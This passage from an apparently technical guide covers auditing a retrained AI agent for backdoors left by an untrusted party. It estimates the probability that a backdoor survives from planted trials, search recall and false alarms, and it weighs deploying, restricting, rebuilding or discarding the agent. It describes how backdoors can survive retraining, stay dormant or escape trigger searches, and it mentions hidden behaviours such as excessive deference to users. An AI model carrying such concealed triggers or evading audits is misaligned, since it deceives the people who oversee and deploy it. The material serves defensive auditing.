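| 5% | 4.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 12.7% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 36.7% | 9.1% |

The company could base its starting probability on the planted copies. If 12 of its 60 planted backdoors survived retraining, 20% is a natural choice, but it depends on the transfer assumption and assumes the stranger planted a backdoor. If the company has no incident pointing to a backdoor and thinks it equally likely that the stranger planted nothing, the starting probability is 10%. Because the planted trial was used to set this figure, the company shouldn't count it again as a separate test.

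Recall is the less reliable number. Yan and colleagues showed that it changes with how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor. The company also needs to measure recall on backdoors that have survived retraining, and it has only 12 of those. If its search finds 11 of the 12, the estimated recall is 92%, which would give a probability of 2.0%. But the company can only be 95% confident that the true recall is above 66%, and at 66% the probability is 7.8%.

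The false alarm rate also matters, even when the search flags nothing in the company's agent. If the search has 42% recall and never flags a clean model, a pass lowers the probability of a backdoor from 20% to 12.7%. If it wrongly flags 30% of clean models, a pass lowers the probability only to 17.2%, because a clean model is less likely to pass. A positive result from that search would raise the probability only to 26%.

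### Tests that miss the same backdoors

It's tempting to run a second search with 42% recall and multiply the two chances of a miss, which gives $0.58^2=0.34$ and a final probability of 7.8%. That is right only if the second search is as good at finding the backdoors the first one missed as it is at finding the rest. If both find rare words and miss writing styles, the second adds nothing, and the probability stays at 12.7%. The correct calculation is

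$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{first misses})\times P(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first missed})$$

Sheshadri and colleagues' results show the size of the error. Using chat alone, their agent identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. Given summaries from Petri, a tool that holds long test conversations with the model, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Both versions of the agent therefore average about 60% recall over the two behaviours.

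The company gains more from running a different test than from repeating the same one. Suppose that the two behaviours are equally common and that runs are independent for a given behaviour. Two runs of the chat version would then both miss 27% of the time, rather than the 16% or so obtained by multiplying the averages, because the second run has the same difficulty with deference as the first. If the company ran each version once, both runs would miss only 15% of the time.

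The auditor can avoid estimating these overlaps by treating the whole set of tests as one. They run every test on each withheld copy whose backdoor survived, and the share of those copies that pass every test replaces $1-r$ in the formula. Running the same tests on the clean copies gives the matching false-alarm rate, which will be higher than for any single test because each added test is another chance to flag a harmless model.

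### What a pass supports

| Test | Access needed | What a pass supports | How a pass can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts before and after | Outputs | The harm is rare on prompts like these | None of the prompts contains the trigger |
| Blind trial with planted backdoors | The original weights and the retraining program | This retraining removes backdoors like the planted ones | The attacker's backdoor is of another kind |
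| Replay of a logged incident | Outputs and the complete log | That input no longer causes the harm | Another trigger works, or the backdoor is dormant |
| Trigger search | Usually weights; outputs for some scans | No working trigger of the kinds the search reliably finds | Recall is low for the trigger the attacker used |
| Traces in weights or activations | Weights and usually a clean reference model | No sign of a backdoor, if the signal tracks behaviour in planted copies | Retraining erased the trace but left the behaviour |
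| Retuning test | Weights, a control model and a known or recovered trigger | The backdoor tied to that trigger isn't dormant | The recovered trigger is incomplete, or the retraining made the model slow to learn anything |
| Open-ended investigation | Outputs, and weights for some tools | Investigators of known recall found nothing | They looked for familiar triggers and harms |

An auditor who can see only outputs can run the first and third tests, a limited search and an investigation. If the owner refuses access to the weights, the auditor should say so next to the verdict, because a pass then rests on the tests least likely to find a hidden trigger.

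### What to report

The audit report should identify the exact version of the model by a checksum of its weights. It should include the claim the auditor tested, with the harm and threshold, and identify who planted the backdoors, retrained the model and scored the results. For the blind trial, it should give the number of backdoors of each type, the ASR for each backdoor before and after retraining, and the results on the clean copies.

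For each search, the report should give the recall on surviving planted backdoors, the number of copies used to measure it, and the suspected triggers the auditor ruled out, with reasons. It should also give the starting probability and the reason for it, so that a reader who disagrees can redo the calculation. The final probability should be a range, perhaps 2% to 8% in the company's case, with a warning that it covers only backdoors like the planted ones.

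### Deploy, restrict, rebuild or discard

If any trigger still causes the harm in the retrained model but not in a clean model, the retraining has failed, regardless of the other test results. The company can change the retraining and ask for a new audit with new planted triggers.

If nobody finds a working trigger, the decision depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a successful attack would cost the company £10 million, and there is a 10% chance that the stranger would use a surviving backdoor. The expected loss from deploying the agent is then

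$$\text{P(backdoor remains)}\times 0.1\times \text{£10 million}$$

At 2.4% this comes to about £24,000, and at 12.7% to £127,000. If fine-tuning the trusted base model from scratch would cost £60,000, including the value of the lost skills, the company should deploy the agent in the first case and rebuild it in the second. The range of 2% to 8% gives losses of £20,000 to £80,000, which could be below or above the cost of rebuilding. The company could then pay for more planted backdoors to estimate the recall more precisely, or restrict the agent.

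Restricting the agent limits what a surviving backdoor could do. The company could run it on a machine with no internet access and have a person approve every download. Reese and colleagues likewise advise organisations to combine checks on a model's origin with filtering and monitoring while it runs, since no single safeguard is enough. If the restrictions cut the possible loss to £1 million, a 12.7% chance of a surviving backdoor would still mean an expected loss of £127,000, plus the value of any usefulness lost to the restrictions. They protect only against the harms they block, so an agent that can't download anything can still write insecure code.

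Rebuilding from a trusted checkpoint makes sense when one exists and the lost skills are easy to replace. It is also the better choice when planted backdoors of a plausible type keep surviving the retraining, or when the auditor can't get enough access to test it. A company should discard the agent if it has no trusted checkpoint, has no way to restrict the agent, and can't accept even a few per cent chance of the harm.
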